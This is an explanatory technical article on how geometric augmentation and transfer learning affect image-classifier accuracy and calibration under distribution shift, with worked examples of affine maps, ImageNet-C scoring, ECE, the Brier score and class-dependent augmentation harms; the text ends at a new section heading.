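# Geometric data augmentation and transfer learning for classifier reliability under distribution shift

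## What do geometric augmentation, transfer learning and reliability under shift mean?

An image classifier assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list and attaches a confidence to the choice. Suppose someone trains one to tell cats from dogs using only upright, in-focus photographs. An animal shelter then runs it on volunteers' phone pictures, many of them tilted and some blurred by a moving hand. The animals are much the same, but tilt and blur change the pixel values, which are the classifier's only input. The classifier may now make more mistakes. It may also still report 90% confidence when it is wrong, which is arguably worse, because nobody at the shelter then knows which answers to check.

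The difference between the training photographs and the shelter's photographs is a distribution shift, and engineers have two common remedies for it. Geometric augmentation means training on extra copies of the images that are rotated, translated, scaled, sheared, cropped or flipped, with the label unchanged. This is meant to teach the network to give the same output despite these changes, a property called invariance. Transfer learning means starting from a network already trained on other data, often a much larger collection.

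Whether geometric augmentation or transfer learning makes a classifier reliable depends partly on whether one measures accuracy, the share of right answers, or calibration, how closely the classifier's stated confidence matches its actual accuracy. It also depends on the shift. Rotated training copies imitate the tilt in the shelter's photographs, but it is less clear that they imitate the blur, and even less clear that they imitate a new camera. The hard question about both methods is when a gain on the imitated kind of shift carries over to other kinds.

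### Moving pixels

The transformations in geometric augmentation are nearly all affine maps. An affine map keeps straight lines straight and parallel lines parallel, though it may change lengths and angles. Software usually applies it backwards: for each pixel of the new image, it works out which point of the old image to read. Jaderberg, Simonyan and colleagues (2015), in *Spatial Transformer Networks*, write this as a matrix with two rows and three columns:

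$$\begin{bmatrix} a & b & c \\ d & e & f \end{bmatrix} \quad\text{meaning}\quad x_s = a\,x_t + b\,y_t + c, \qquad y_s = d\,x_t + e\,y_t + f$$

Here $(x_t, y_t)$ is a position in the new (target) image and $(x_s, y_s)$ the matching position in the old (source) image. The third column adds a fixed offset, which a two-by-two matrix cannot do because it always sends the origin to itself. With the origin at the centre of the picture, rotation by an angle $\alpha$, translation, scaling and horizontal shear are, in that order:

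$$\begin{bmatrix} \cos\alpha & -\sin\alpha & 0 \\ \sin\alpha & \cos\alpha & 0 \end{bmatrix} \quad \begin{bmatrix} 1 & 0 & t_x \\ 0 & 1 & t_y \end{bmatrix} \quad \begin{bmatrix} s_x & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & s_y & 0 \end{bmatrix} \quad \begin{bmatrix} 1 & k & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \end{bmatrix}$$

Because the map runs from the new image to the old one, its numbers have the reverse effect on the image. Setting $s_x = s_y = 0.5$ reads only the middle half of the old image in each direction and doubles the size of what is there. A crop is a scaling plus an offset, and a mirror flip is $s_x = -1$. Several steps can be combined by adding a bottom row of 0, 0, 1 to each matrix and multiplying the matrices, and the order of multiplication can affect the result. Six numbers are enough for all of these changes, but perspective, where parallel lines converge as the camera moves round an object, needs a projective map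 of the plane, which has eight.

Training code draws these numbers at random within limits. *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* (2019) uses rotations of up to 30 degrees and translations of up to 3 pixels, about a tenth of the image's width. *Beyond Nearest Neighbor Interpolation in Data Augmentation* (Rukundo, 2025) rotates medical images by up to 45 degrees in either direction and resizes them by up to a fifth. The limits matter because the label has to stay correct, and a handwritten 6 turned upside down becomes a 9.

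The computed source point rarely falls exactly on a pixel. For a rotation of 30 degrees, the new pixel 10 pixels to the right of the centre has its source at $x_s = 8.66$ and $y_s = 5$, between the old pixels at columns 8 and 9. If those pixels have brightness 200 and 100, nearest-neighbour interpolation copies the closer one and returns 100. Bilinear interpolation weights the surrounding pixels (four in general, two here) by how close they are and returns 0.34 × 200 + 0.66 × 100 = 134.

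Rukundo describes bilinear interpolation and related methods as low-pass filters, which smooth away fine detail, and notes that nearest-neighbour interpolation produces jagged edges. Nearest-neighbour interpolation needs less computation, and *Stride Independent Patching for Deep Learning* (2026) uses it for that reason. Shrinking an image with bilinear interpolation can also produce aliasing, false patterns that appear when the new grid is too coarse for the detail in the old one. Only mirror flips, quarter turns and translations by whole pixels avoid these problems, because they map pixels exactly onto the grid. A rotated training copy is therefore usually also slightly smoothed or slightly jagged, which complicates any claim that a network trained "only on rotations" was never exposed to blur.

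Then there are the corners. A square picture turned by 30 degrees inside its own frame leaves about 15% of the frame empty and pushes the same amount of picture out of view. The survey *Image Data Augmentation for Deep Learning* (2022) calls this the padding effect, and the usual filling is black. There are alternatives:

- *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (2017) tries mirror padding, which fills the gap with a reflection of the image at its border.
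- A "black canvas" surrounds the picture with black before the transformation, so that nothing leaves the frame.
- *Internal Representations of Vision Models Through the Lens of Frames* (2022) gives a recipe that avoids empty corners for small angles: enlarge the image eightfold, rotate it by 5 degrees, cut 20 pixels off every side, and shrink it back.

Rotating an image in software can leave black corners, which a photograph taken with a tilted phone doesn't have. Software rotation therefore only approximates a tilted photograph, and how closely it does so depends on choices that many papers mention only in an appendix.

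### Kinds of shift, and two standard tests

Researchers call the distribution that supplied the training images in-distribution and any other out-of-distribution. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, measure a classifier $f$ by its average loss (a penalty for wrong or hesitant answers) on fresh images from each:

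$$L_{\mathrm{id}}(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_{\mathrm{id}}}[\ell(f(x),y)], \qquad L_{\mathrm{ood}}(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_{\mathrm{ood}}}[\ell(f(x),y)]$$

The weakness of this notation is that it covers every kind of shift without distinguishing between them. Tilted images, foggy images and images from a new hospital are all written as $P_{\mathrm{ood}}$.

A shift is matched if its transformation was also an augmentation in the classifier's training, and unmatched otherwise. The same set of tilted photographs is matched for a network trained on rotated copies and unmatched for one trained without them. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) explain in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* that a developer who knows the test distortions in advance can trivially adapt the model by adding them to the training set, and that a good score is then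 little evidence of how the model handles distortions the developer didn't anticipate.

Shifts also differ in their source. A corruption is a low-level distortion, such as blur, noise, fog or compression, that leaves the content recognisable. A natural shift arises when real data are collected. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, use "natural" only for datasets of unmodified images and "synthetic" for shifts made by altering existing images to test robustness. Their natural examples include ImageNetV2, a new test set that repeats the collection process of ImageNet (a standard set of about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes), and ObjectNet, which shows objects in a variety of scenes. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*,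 add medical examples, such as mammograms from a different scanner or tissue slides from another hospital with a different staining protocol. No one can write down the function that turns one hospital's slides into another's, so a natural shift is never matched in the strict sense, although parts of it may resemble an augmentation.

ImageNet-C is a standard benchmark for robustness to image corruptions. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, built it by applying 15 corruption types to ImageNet's validation images at five severities each, producing 75 corrupted versions of the validation set.

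| Group | Corruption types |
|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian, shot, impulse |
| Blur | defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom |
| Weather | snow, frost, fog, brightness |
| Digital | contrast, elastic, pixelation, JPEG compression |

CIFAR-10-C does the same to the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, which are 32 by 32 pixels and fall into ten classes. Neither set contains a rotation or translation of the whole image. The closest corruption is the elastic type, which stretches and contracts small regions.

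Under the rules, researchers should not train on the 15 corruption types, and should say so if they do. They may still use ordinary cropping and mirroring. They can tune on four extra corruptions, one from each group: speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and saturation. Some researchers also avoid augmentations that resemble the test corruptions. Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019) excluded contrast, colour, brightness and sharpness changes from *AUGMIX*, a method that blends several augmented copies of an image, because these changes overlap with the test. They also used no noise or blur.

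Scoring on ImageNet-C takes a detour through AlexNet, a network from 2012 that serves as a yardstick. Some corruptions are simply harder than others, so the benchmark divides a classifier's errors by AlexNet's. With $E_{s,c}$ for the error rate on corruption $c$ at severity $s$, the corruption error is

$$\mathrm{CE}_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^{\mathrm{AlexNet}}}$$

and the mean of the 15 values is the mean corruption error, or mCE. Take invented figures for fog. If a classifier errs on 30, 35, 40, 50 and 65% of the images as the fog thickens, and AlexNet on 60, 75, 80, 90 and 95%, the sums are 220 and 400 and the corruption error is 55%. This does not mean that the classifier gets 55% of foggy images wrong (it gets 44% wrong on average). It means that it makes 55% as many errors as AlexNet.

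A low mCE may only mean that the classifier is more accurate in general. Relative mCE therefore subtracts each model's clean error from its error at every severity, in both the numerator and the denominator. If the clean errors are 20% for the classifier and 44% for AlexNet, the fog example becomes (220 − 100) / (400 − 220) = 67%. The classifier's advantage over AlexNet is smaller by this measure because part of it already existed on clean images.

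For CIFAR-10-C, Hendrycks and colleagues instead average the plain error rates over severities and corruptions, without using AlexNet as a baseline. *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020) reports both kinds of average for ImageNet-C and notes that papers have used slightly different pipelines to produce the images. A difference of about a point between two papers' scores probably means little unless both used the same image files and the same AlexNet error rates.

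### Reusing a trained network

The classifiers in question are neural networks: stacks of layers that turn one list of numbers into another by means of adjustable weights. Training shows the network labelled examples and changes the weights, a little at a time, in whatever direction lowers the loss. For transfer learning it helps to cut the stack near the top. Kumar and colleagues write

$$f_{v,B}(x) = v^{\top} g_B(x)$$

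where $g_B$, the feature extractor with weights $B$, converts an image $x$ into a list of $k$ features, and the head $v$ combines these into a score. With several classes there is one such $v$ for each.

Pretraining supplies a starting value $B_0$ for the extractor. The pretraining data may be labelled, as in ImageNet, or unlabelled. People call a large network a foundation model when it is pretrained on very broad data and meant for many uses. The old head was trained for the pretraining task, so the developer replaces it with a new one for cats and dogs, usually starting from random weights, and chooses how much of the network to train.

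Linear probing freezes the extractor at $B_0$ and trains only the head. With 1,000 features and ten classes, the head has 10,000 weights, and one can compute the features of every training image once and store them. Full fine-tuning also starts from $B_0$ but trains $v$ and $B$ together. It minimises the same loss as training from scratch and differs only in its starting point. One can also probe first and fine-tune afterwards, so that the head is no longer random when the extractor starts to change.

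Augmentation can enter at any of these stages, and "augmentation plus transfer learning" can therefore mean quite different things. Rotated copies during pretraining shape $B_0$ itself. During full fine-tuning they can reshape the extractor for the new task. During linear probing they reach only the head, which has to make do with whatever the frozen features preserve about a tilted cat. (Storing the features once no longer works then either, because each rotated copy has features of its own.)

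### Confidence, and how to check it

The softmax function converts the head's raw scores, called logits, into probabilities by exponentiating each score and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The largest probability is the classifier's confidence. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) define a classifier as perfectly calibrated if, among all predictions made with confidence $p$, a fraction $p$ is correct. For example, about 80 of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8 should be correct.

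Real test sets are finite and confidences vary continuously, so one has to group predictions. The expected calibration error, ECE, sorts $n$ predictions into $M$ equal intervals of confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin $B_m$, and weights the gaps by the bins' sizes:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

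In an invented example, the cat-and-dog classifier labels ten upright, sharp photographs and then tilted, blurred versions of the same ten. Its confidence for each photograph stays the same across both versions to keep the arithmetic simple.

| Photographs | Confidence | Upright and sharp | Tilted and blurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | 0.9 | right | right |
| 5 | 0.9 | right | wrong |
| 6 to 8 | 0.8 | right | right |
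| 9 | 0.8 | right | wrong |
| 10 | 0.8 | wrong | wrong |

With ten bins of width 0.1, the two confidence levels fall into separate bins, each holding five predictions. On the upright photographs, the classifier is right five times out of five at 0.9 and four out of five at 0.8, so ECE is 0.5 × |1.0 − 0.9| + 0.5 × |0.8 − 0.8| = 0.05. On the tilted ones, it is right four times out of five at 0.9 and three out of five at 0.8, so ECE is 0.5 × |0.8 − 0.9| + 0.5 × |0.6 − 0.8| = 0.15. Accuracy has dropped from 90% to 70% while confidence has stayed the same, so the classifier is now overconfident.

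The usual fix is temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by one constant $T$ before the softmax. A $T$ above 1 lowers confidences and a $T$ below 1 raises them. The order of the classes does not change, so the predicted class stays the same. One fits $T$ on held-out validation images by minimising the negative log-likelihood, a loss that penalises confident mistakes heavily. Guo and colleagues assume that these images come from the same distribution as the test images, and in the example, calibration gets worse when that assumption fails. Fitting $T$ to the ten upright photographs gives about 0.72, because the classifier was if anything underconfident on them. This $T$ raises confidences of 0.9 and 0.8 to 0.95 and 0.87, and ECE on the tilted photographs rises from 0.15 to 0.21.

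Fitting $T$ to the tilted photographs instead gives a value close to 2. With two classes, setting $T = 2$ takes the square root of the odds. A confidence of 0.9 is odds of 9 to 1, which become 3 to 1, or a confidence of 0.75. Likewise, 0.8 becomes 0.67.

| Photographs and temperature | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upright, T = 1 | 90% | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| Tilted, T = 1 | 70% | 0.15 | 0.45 |
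| Upright, T = 2 | 90% | 0.19 | 0.24 |
| Tilted, T = 2 | 70% | 0.06 | 0.41 |

Accuracy and calibration can move in opposite directions. In the two lower rows, the softened classifier loses 20 points of accuracy from upright to tilted photographs, but its ECE improves from 0.19 to 0.06 because its accuracy has fallen to about the level of its confidence. If retraining on rotated copies corrected its predictions for photographs 5 and 9 without changing any confidence, accuracy on the tilted set would return to 90%, but ECE would worsen to 0.19.

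Another weakness of ECE, which Roschewitz and colleagues point out, is that it depends on the bins. With five bins of width 0.2 instead of ten, all the softened predictions on tilted photographs fall into one bin, where slight underconfidence at 0.75 cancels slight overconfidence at 0.67. The ECE drops from 0.06 to less than 0.01, although the predictions are unchanged. Hendrycks and colleagues use a variant, the RMS calibration error, which is the square root of the average squared gap. It still requires bins, and theirs hold 100 predictions each.

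The Brier score in the last column does not. It takes the squared difference between each predicted probability $\hat{p}_k$ and the truth $y_k$ (1 for the correct class, 0 for the others), adds these up over the $C$ classes and averages over the predictions:

$$\mathrm{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{k=1}^{C}\left(\hat{p}_k^{\,i} - y_k^{\,i}\right)^2$$

The Brier score is 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02 for a right answer at confidence 0.9 and 0.9² + 0.9² = 1.62 for a wrong one. Lower is better, as with ECE, but the Brier score measures more than calibration. When computed only from the probability of the class the classifier named, which halves the score if there are two classes, it equals the mean squared calibration gap plus a term called refinement. Refinement is the average of $a(1-a)$, where $a$ is the accuracy at each confidence level, and it is large when right and wrong answers have the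 same confidence. For the softened classifier, the shift cuts the calibration term from 0.040 to 0.003 but raises refinement from 0.08 to 0.20, so the Brier score gets worse while ECE gets better.

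## Why does training on transformed images work, and when does it backfire?

Ordinary training looks for weights $\theta$ that minimise the average loss over the $n$ training images. Augmentation changes one detail: each time the program uses an image, it draws a random transformation $g$, computes the loss on the transformed copy and adjusts the weights to lower that loss. Chen, Dobriban and Lee (2019), in *A Group-Theoretic Framework for Data Augmentation*, show that these steps follow, on average, the gradient of an augmented loss:

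$$\bar R_n(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \bar L(\theta, X_i), \qquad \bar L(\theta, X) = \mathbb{E}_{g\sim Q}\,[L(\theta, gX)]$$

Here $X_i$ is an image and its label, $g$ is a transformation that acts only on the image, and $Q$ is the distribution from which $g is drawn, for example rotations by any angle from −30 to 30 degrees with equal probability. Augmentation replaces the loss on each image with the average loss over its transformed copies. If $Q$ covers the full circle, the average is over the image rotated to every angle, a set called the image's orbit.

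### Lower variance at no cost in bias

A training set is a random sample, so the loss on it differs by chance from the loss over all the images the classifier might meet. Averaging over orbits reduces this chance variation under one assumption: transformed images are exactly as likely as the originals, so that $gX$ has the same distribution as $X$ for every $g$. Let $f(X)$ be any number that depends on a random image, such as its loss at some fixed weights, and let $\bar f(X) = \mathbb{E}_g[f(gX)]$ be its orbit average. The mean stays the same, because $f(gX)$ has the same mean as $f(X)$ for every $g$:

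$$\mathbb{E}_X[\bar f(X)] = \mathbb{E}_g\,\mathbb{E}_X[f(gX)] = \mathbb{E}_X[f(X)]$$

For the variance, let both the image and the transformation be random. The law of total variance splits the variance of $f(gX)$ into the variance between orbits and the average variance within them:

$$\mathrm{Var}_{X,g}[f(gX)] = \mathrm{Var}_X[\bar f(X)] + \mathbb{E}_X\bigl[\mathrm{Var}_g[f(gX)]\bigr]$$

By the assumption, the left-hand side equals $\mathrm{Var}[f(X)]$. Hence

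$$\mathrm{Var}[\bar f(X)] = \mathrm{Var}[f(X)] - \mathbb{E}_X\bigl[\mathrm{Var}_g[f(gX)]\bigr]$$

The last term cannot be negative before its minus sign, so the orbit average never varies more than the original quantity.

Suppose the animal shelter has two cats and photographs each equally often facing left and facing right. At the current weights, the losses are 0.2 and 0.6 for the first cat and 1.0 and 1.4 for the second. Their mean is 0.8 and their variance is 0.20. If the program averages each photograph's loss with that of its mirror image, the losses become 0.4 for the first cat and 1.2 for the second. The mean is still 0.8, but the variance falls to 0.16 because averaging removes the variance of 0.04 within each cat's pair. The variance of an average over $n$ photographs is the variance for one photograph divided by $n$, so mirroring reduces it here as much as taking 25% more photographs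 would.

*On the Benefits of Invariance in Neural Networks* (2020) restates this result as a form of Rao–Blackwellisation, a classical technique that improves an estimate by averaging out variation irrelevant to the answer. The paper does this averaging by conditioning on the orbit. The argument holds even when some transformations have no inverse. Cropping irreversibly removes part of the picture, but the variance still falls as long as cropped images are as likely as whole ones.

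Chen and colleagues connect a steadier loss estimate to a better classifier through an upper bound on a trained model's extra loss on new images. They show that augmentation can only lower the part of the bound that depends on the model's flexibility. They also bound the error in the weights, but only for bowl-shaped losses with a single minimum, and a deep network's loss does not have that shape. In a simulation with vectors of 100 numbers whose distribution stays the same when the numbers are put in reverse order, augmentation halved the mean squared error, as the theory predicts. On CIFAR-10, flips and crops raised the accuracy of an 18-layer network (ResNet-18), especially with only half the training data.

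The benefit of augmentation depends on how much the gradient varies across an image's transformed copies. If every copy gives the same gradient, the copies are redundant. Shifting images can help even a convolutional network such as ResNet-18, which already applies the same filters at every position. In *Grounding inductive biases in natural images*, Bouchacourt, Ibrahim and Morcos (2021) trained ResNet-18 on ImageNet and got 63.5% accuracy without augmentation and 70.1% with the usual random crops, which vary both position and size. Random translation alone, by up to 30% of the image's width and height, reached 69.1%, about 86% of the gain from crops. A likely reason is that shared filters make a network's features move with an object (equivariance) but don't guarantee the same output wherever the object is (invariance). Bouchacourt et al. measured both properties in an untrained ResNet-18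 and found that it was equivariant to translation but not invariant.

### A penalty on sensitive weights

Least-squares regression shows what augmentation does to the weights. Lin, Kaushik and colleagues (2022), in *The good, the bad and the ugly sides of data augmentation*, study a linear model, which scores an image by a weighted sum $\theta^\top x$ of its features and pays the squared difference between the score and a target $y$. Write a transformed copy as $x + d$, and suppose that the change $d$ averages to zero over the random transformations. The expected loss for one image is then

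$$\mathbb{E}_d\bigl[(\theta^\top (x+d) - y)^2\bigr] = (\theta^\top x - y)^2 + \mathbb{E}_d\bigl[(\theta^\top d)^2\bigr]$$

because the cross-term contains $\mathbb{E}[d] = 0$. Over all $n$ images the loss is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} (\theta^\top x_i - y_i)^2 + n\,\theta^\top C\,\theta$$

where $C$ is the average covariance matrix of the copies around their originals. The first part is the ordinary training loss. The second is a penalty on any combination of weights that makes the score change when the image is transformed.

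A simple example has one cat with target +1, one dog with target −1, and two features. The first feature is ear shape, which is +1 for the cat and −1 for the dog, and tilting the photograph does not change it. The second is the direction the animal leans, which happens to be right (+1) for the cat and left (−1) for the dog. Tilting a photograph adds or subtracts 0.5 from the lean with equal probability.

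| Weight on ears, weight on lean | Loss on the two originals | Added penalty | Augmented loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0 | 2 × 0.5² × 0.5² | 0.125 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 2 × 1² × 0.5² | 0.5 |

All three settings fit the two originals perfectly, so ordinary training provides no basis for choosing among them. Augmented training favors the first, which does not depend on the accidental lean.

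Adding independent noise to every feature, by contrast, makes $C$ a multiple of the identity matrix and penalises all weights equally, which statisticians call ridge regression. A geometric transformation penalises only the directions in which it moves the image, so the benefit may not extend to a shift that training did not imitate. Suppose blur raises or lowers the ear feature by 0.5 and does not change the lean. The expected squared error per photograph is then 0.25 for the classifier that relies entirely on ears and 0.0625 for the one that divides its weight, which means training on tilt has quadrupled the error under blur. If blur disturbed only the lean, the classifier that relies on ears would have no error. The penalty depends only on the transformations in $Q$, so predicting the effect of any other shift also requires knowing which features that shift disturbs.

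Measurements on real networks are consistent with this narrowness. Bouchacourt and colleagues measured the distance between a network's internal representations of an image and its transformed copy, and compared it with the distance for two unrelated images. Training with random crops and flips slightly increased invariance to translation, barely increased invariance to scale, and had no consistent effect on invariance to the other transformations they tried.

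The penalty also introduces bias when the sensitive feature is informative. Suppose the task is to tell a forward slash from a backslash and lean is the only feature. With a tilt of 0.5 as before, training minimises $(1-b)^2 + 0.25\,b^2$ for the weight $b$, which gives 0.8 instead of the correct 1. All scores are then 20% too close to zero, even for upright slashes, but a classifier that uses only the sign of the score still labels every upright slash correctly. Lin and colleagues find more generally that the bias from augmentation is often harmless in classification, but that in regression with more weights than training examples it can easily outweigh the reduction in variance.

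Their analysis also covers transformed copies that do not average to the original. For example, the average of a photograph over many rotation angles is a circular smear. In their general formula, the average copy replaces the original in the first part of the loss, so a linear classifier on raw pixels learns from smeared pictures when it trains on rotated ones. A deep network is not linear in its pixels, so for deep networks this calculation describes a tendency rather than the exact result of training.

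### Rare orientations

The assumption that all orientations are equally likely is false for ordinary photographs, even for small rotations. If turning every picture by 30 degrees left the distribution unchanged, six such turns would too, and upside-down cats would be as common as upright ones.

In the 2020 conference version of their paper, Chen, Dobriban and Lee drop the exact assumption and bound the resulting bias:

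$$\bigl|\,\mathbb{E}[\bar f(X)] - \mathbb{E}[f(X)]\,\bigr| \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_g\bigl[W_1(f(gX), f(X))\bigr]$$

The Wasserstein distance $W_1$ is the smallest average distance that the values of one distribution must move to turn it into the other. It is zero when transformed and original images are equally likely. A wider set of transformations generally reduces variance more but adds more bias, which is called the invariance-variance tradeoff.

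Suppose that only 40% of the shelter's photographs show a cat facing right. With the same losses as before, the true mean loss is 0.76, but mirroring still gives 0.8, a bias of 0.04. Mirroring also reduces the variance from 0.1984 to 0.16. With $n$ photographs, the expected squared error of the estimated loss is $0.1984/n$ without mirroring and $0.16/n + 0.0016$ with it. Mirroring therefore gives the better estimate only with fewer than 24 photographs, because adding photographs reduces the variance but not the bias.

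However, a biased loss estimate need not produce a worse classifier. If a network is flexible enough to recognise cats facing either way, the same weights can minimise both the original and the augmented loss. The bias is also relative to the mix of orientations in the training data. If volunteers tilt their phones more often than the training photographers tilted their cameras, a loss that gives tilted images more weight may be closer to the expected loss on the volunteers' photos.

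The available evidence suggests that augmentation rarely does much harm, even when some orientations are more common than others in the data. *To Augment or Not to Augment?* (2025) introduces a measure of how far a dataset is from symmetric under a set of transformations. Every benchmark it examines is strongly asymmetric, yet augmentation substantially reduced test performance only on ModelNet40, a dataset of 3D object models. The paper also warns that a model without built-in symmetry may do well on validation data from the training distribution and still fail on transformed inputs, so comparing models only on upright images can understate the benefit of augmentation.

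### Transformations that change the label

A transformation that makes the label wrong is much worse. Suppose a 9 is exactly an upside-down 6, the two digits are equally common, and a program rotates both by random angles of up to 120 degrees either way. A 6 turned by 100 degrees then looks the same as a 9 turned by 80 degrees in the other direction. Half of the rotated 6s are identical to some rotated 9. Those pictures appear in training under both labels equally often, so the best possible output for them is a probability of one half for each label. If the limit is below 90 degrees, no rotated 6 matches a rotated 9.

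Balestriero, Bottou and LeCun, in *The Effects of Regularization and Data Augmentation are Class Dependent* (2022), prove that if some transformed copies of the training images no longer match their labels, and the network has enough capacity to fit all the copies, it learns a function that differs from the true one. Collecting more images and augmenting them in the same way does not help, because the wrong function has a lower augmented loss than the true one.

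Whether a transformation preserves the label can depend on the class. A starfish is recognizable at any angle. A small patch of fur may identify a dog, but a patch of black cloth does not identify an academic gown. Balestriero and colleagues showed progressively smaller crops to six networks pretrained on ImageNet. The networks could recognize some classes from 8% of the image, but their accuracy on others began to fall once the crop contained only about half of it.

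They then trained ResNet-50, a 50-layer network, on ImageNet with random crops of varying strength, 20 times for each setting. As they lowered the smallest allowed crop from the whole image to 8% of it, average accuracy rose, but accuracy fell from 62% to 40% on "academic gown" and from 68% to 46% on "barn spider". In a statistical test, 4.5% of the 1,000 classes did not benefit from the crops (at 95% confidence). For two newer kinds of network, the share was 1.0% (a vision transformer) and 0.1% (ConvNeXt). The loss can also persist when a developer reuses the network for a different task.

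Some classes also fail to benefit from weight decay, which penalizes large weights and involves no transformed images. In the same test on ResNet-50, this was true of 30.3% of the classes, so wrong labels alone cannot explain class-dependent harm. Still, using one crop setting for all classes lowers average accuracy. It is 77.1% with the standard setting, but would be 79.4% if one could combine the best result for each class across all the crop settings.

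### How much of the class-level harm is real?

Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues argue in *Understanding the Detrimental Class-level Effects of Data Augmentation* (2024) that ImageNet's labels exaggerate the damage strong crops do to some classes. ImageNet gives each image a single label, even when several are correct, and some of its classes are practically the same ("sunglass" and "sunglasses"). They rescored the predictions with corrected labels that allow several right answers per image. For the 50 classes that strong crops hurt most, the average drop shrank from 5 points to 1. The number of classes that lost more than 4 points fell from 83 to 37, and none lost more than 11. Barn spider accuracy dropped from 63% to 47% under the original labels, but under the corrected ones the strongest crops gave that class its best accuracy.

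Some harm remained, and they traced it to overlap between classes. A tight crop of a car may contain only a wheel, but its label is still "car". The network then learns to label pictures of wheels as "car", so cropping the car images lowers accuracy on "wheel". Among the confusions in the most affected classes, about 53% were between similar objects, such as a frying pan and a wok. Another 21% involved objects that often appear together, 16% involved nearly identical classes, and 10% involved unrelated ones, such as a bath towel and a pillow.

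This would explain why an earlier remedy failed. Balestriero and colleagues switched off random crops for the classes whose accuracy the crops had reduced, but those classes went on losing accuracy. If the overlap account is right, they had stopped cropping the images of wheels but kept cropping the images of cars, which caused the confusion. Kirichenko and colleagues instead weakened the crops for the classes that the network had begun to predict too often. The table gives accuracy in per cent under the original labels.

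| Random crops in training | All classes | 50 affected classes | Other 950 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong for every class | 76.8 | 53.9 | 78.0 |
| Mild for every class | 74.7 | 59.1 | 75.5 |
| Strong, but none for the affected classes | 76.1 | 43.0 | 77.9 |
| Strong, but weaker for 50 classes named too often | 76.7 | 56.3 | 77.8 |

The affected classes lost almost 11 points when crops were switched off for them. The newer policy gained them 2.4 points and left the overall average nearly unchanged, but that was less than half of what they would have gained from mild crops for all classes. It also requires first training several networks at different augmentation strengths to find which classes cause the confusion. *Understanding and Reducing the Class-Dependent Effects of Data Augmentation* (2024) instead sets up training as a two-player game and reports that, across five datasets, augmentation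 then widens the gap between the best and worst classes by less than usual.

Label ambiguity thus accounts for most of the main reported losses. A developer who cares about one class should still check that class's accuracy separately, because a 20-point drop in one of 1,000 classes lowers the average by only 0.02 points.

### Learning the range from data

Instead of choosing the limits by hand, one can try to learn them together with the network's weights. A method called Augerino does this for affine transformations. With $w$ for the weights of the network $\varphi$, $r$ for the limits of the range and $\mu_r$ for a uniform distribution over transformations within it, Augerino minimises

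$$\mathbb{E}_{g\sim\mu_r}\bigl[\ell(\varphi(gx; w), y)\bigr] - \lambda \|r\|^2$$

The second term rewards wide ranges, with a strength $\lambda$ that the developer chooses. Without this reward, the range tends to shrink to zero, because wider augmentation usually makes the training images harder to fit, even when it would help on new ones. The reward widens the range until the extra loss outweighs it. Augerino also averages the network's outputs over several random copies of each test image.

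A single rotation range doesn't suit every class, because an upside-down 6 looks like a 9. In *Rotating spiders and reflecting dogs*, Mahan, Kvinge and Doster (2021) rotated the handwritten 6s and 9s in the MNIST dataset by up to 45 degrees and all other digits by any angle. Augerino learned a range of about 120 degrees in either direction, a compromise that is far too wide for 6s and 9s. It became less confident about upright 6s, and often still classified a 6 as a 6 after it had been rotated by more than 90 degrees and looked more like a 9.

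Their own version learns a separate range for each class. It reached 97.49% accuracy on test digits rotated in the same way, against 96.90% for Augerino. If the whole difference fell on 6s and 9s, which are about a fifth of the digits, accuracy on those two would differ by roughly 3 points. In a second experiment, where no digit turned by more than 60 degrees and confusion was unlikely, the class-specific version did slightly worse (98.18% against 98.55%). Separate ranges appear to help only where a shared one would change labels. They are also harder to use, because the program has to guess a test image's class from the untransformed image before choosing which copies to average, and a wrong guess selects the wrong range.

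Rommel, Moreau and Gramfort (2022), in *Deep invariant networks with differentiable augmentation layers*, developed AugNet, which learns the kind of transformation as well as its strength. Each of its augmentation layers blends several transformed versions of an image, such as a rotated and a sheared one, and training adjusts both the blending weights and the strengths. Augerino's bonus for large strengths failed when they tried it here, because training put nearly all the weight on a horizontal translation of zero pixels and gave large strengths to transformations with almost no weight. They replaced it with a bonus based on the product of weight and strength, so a transformation adds to the bonus only if it is in use.

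AugNet's developers tested it on copies of two pictures, each rotated to within 45 degrees of upright or upside down. Each picture had a different label in each position. A further rotation of up to 45 degrees keeps the two positions separate, but a larger one can mix them. Both AugNet and Augerino found this 45-degree limit. In this test and in the digit experiments, though, the researchers had put the rotations into the data themselves. Before AugNet appeared, Bouchacourt and colleagues noted that researchers had mostly tried such methods on artificial or artificially transformed data, and that the methods can reduce performance on real images.

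Finding the right limits may not be enough either, because how often each transformation occurs within them also matters. Bouchacourt and colleagues kept the usual crop range of 8% to 100% of the image and changed only how often each size occurred. When small crops dominated, accuracy on ImageNet fell from about 70% to 63.7%, almost the same as with no augmentation. They also found that the transformations that best account for differences between ImageNet photographs of the same class were mostly changes in appearance, such as brightness and colour, and varied by class. A method that learns only rotation, translation, scale and shear cannot add these appearance changes to the training images.

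## How much accuracy does augmentation recover on rotated and shifted images?

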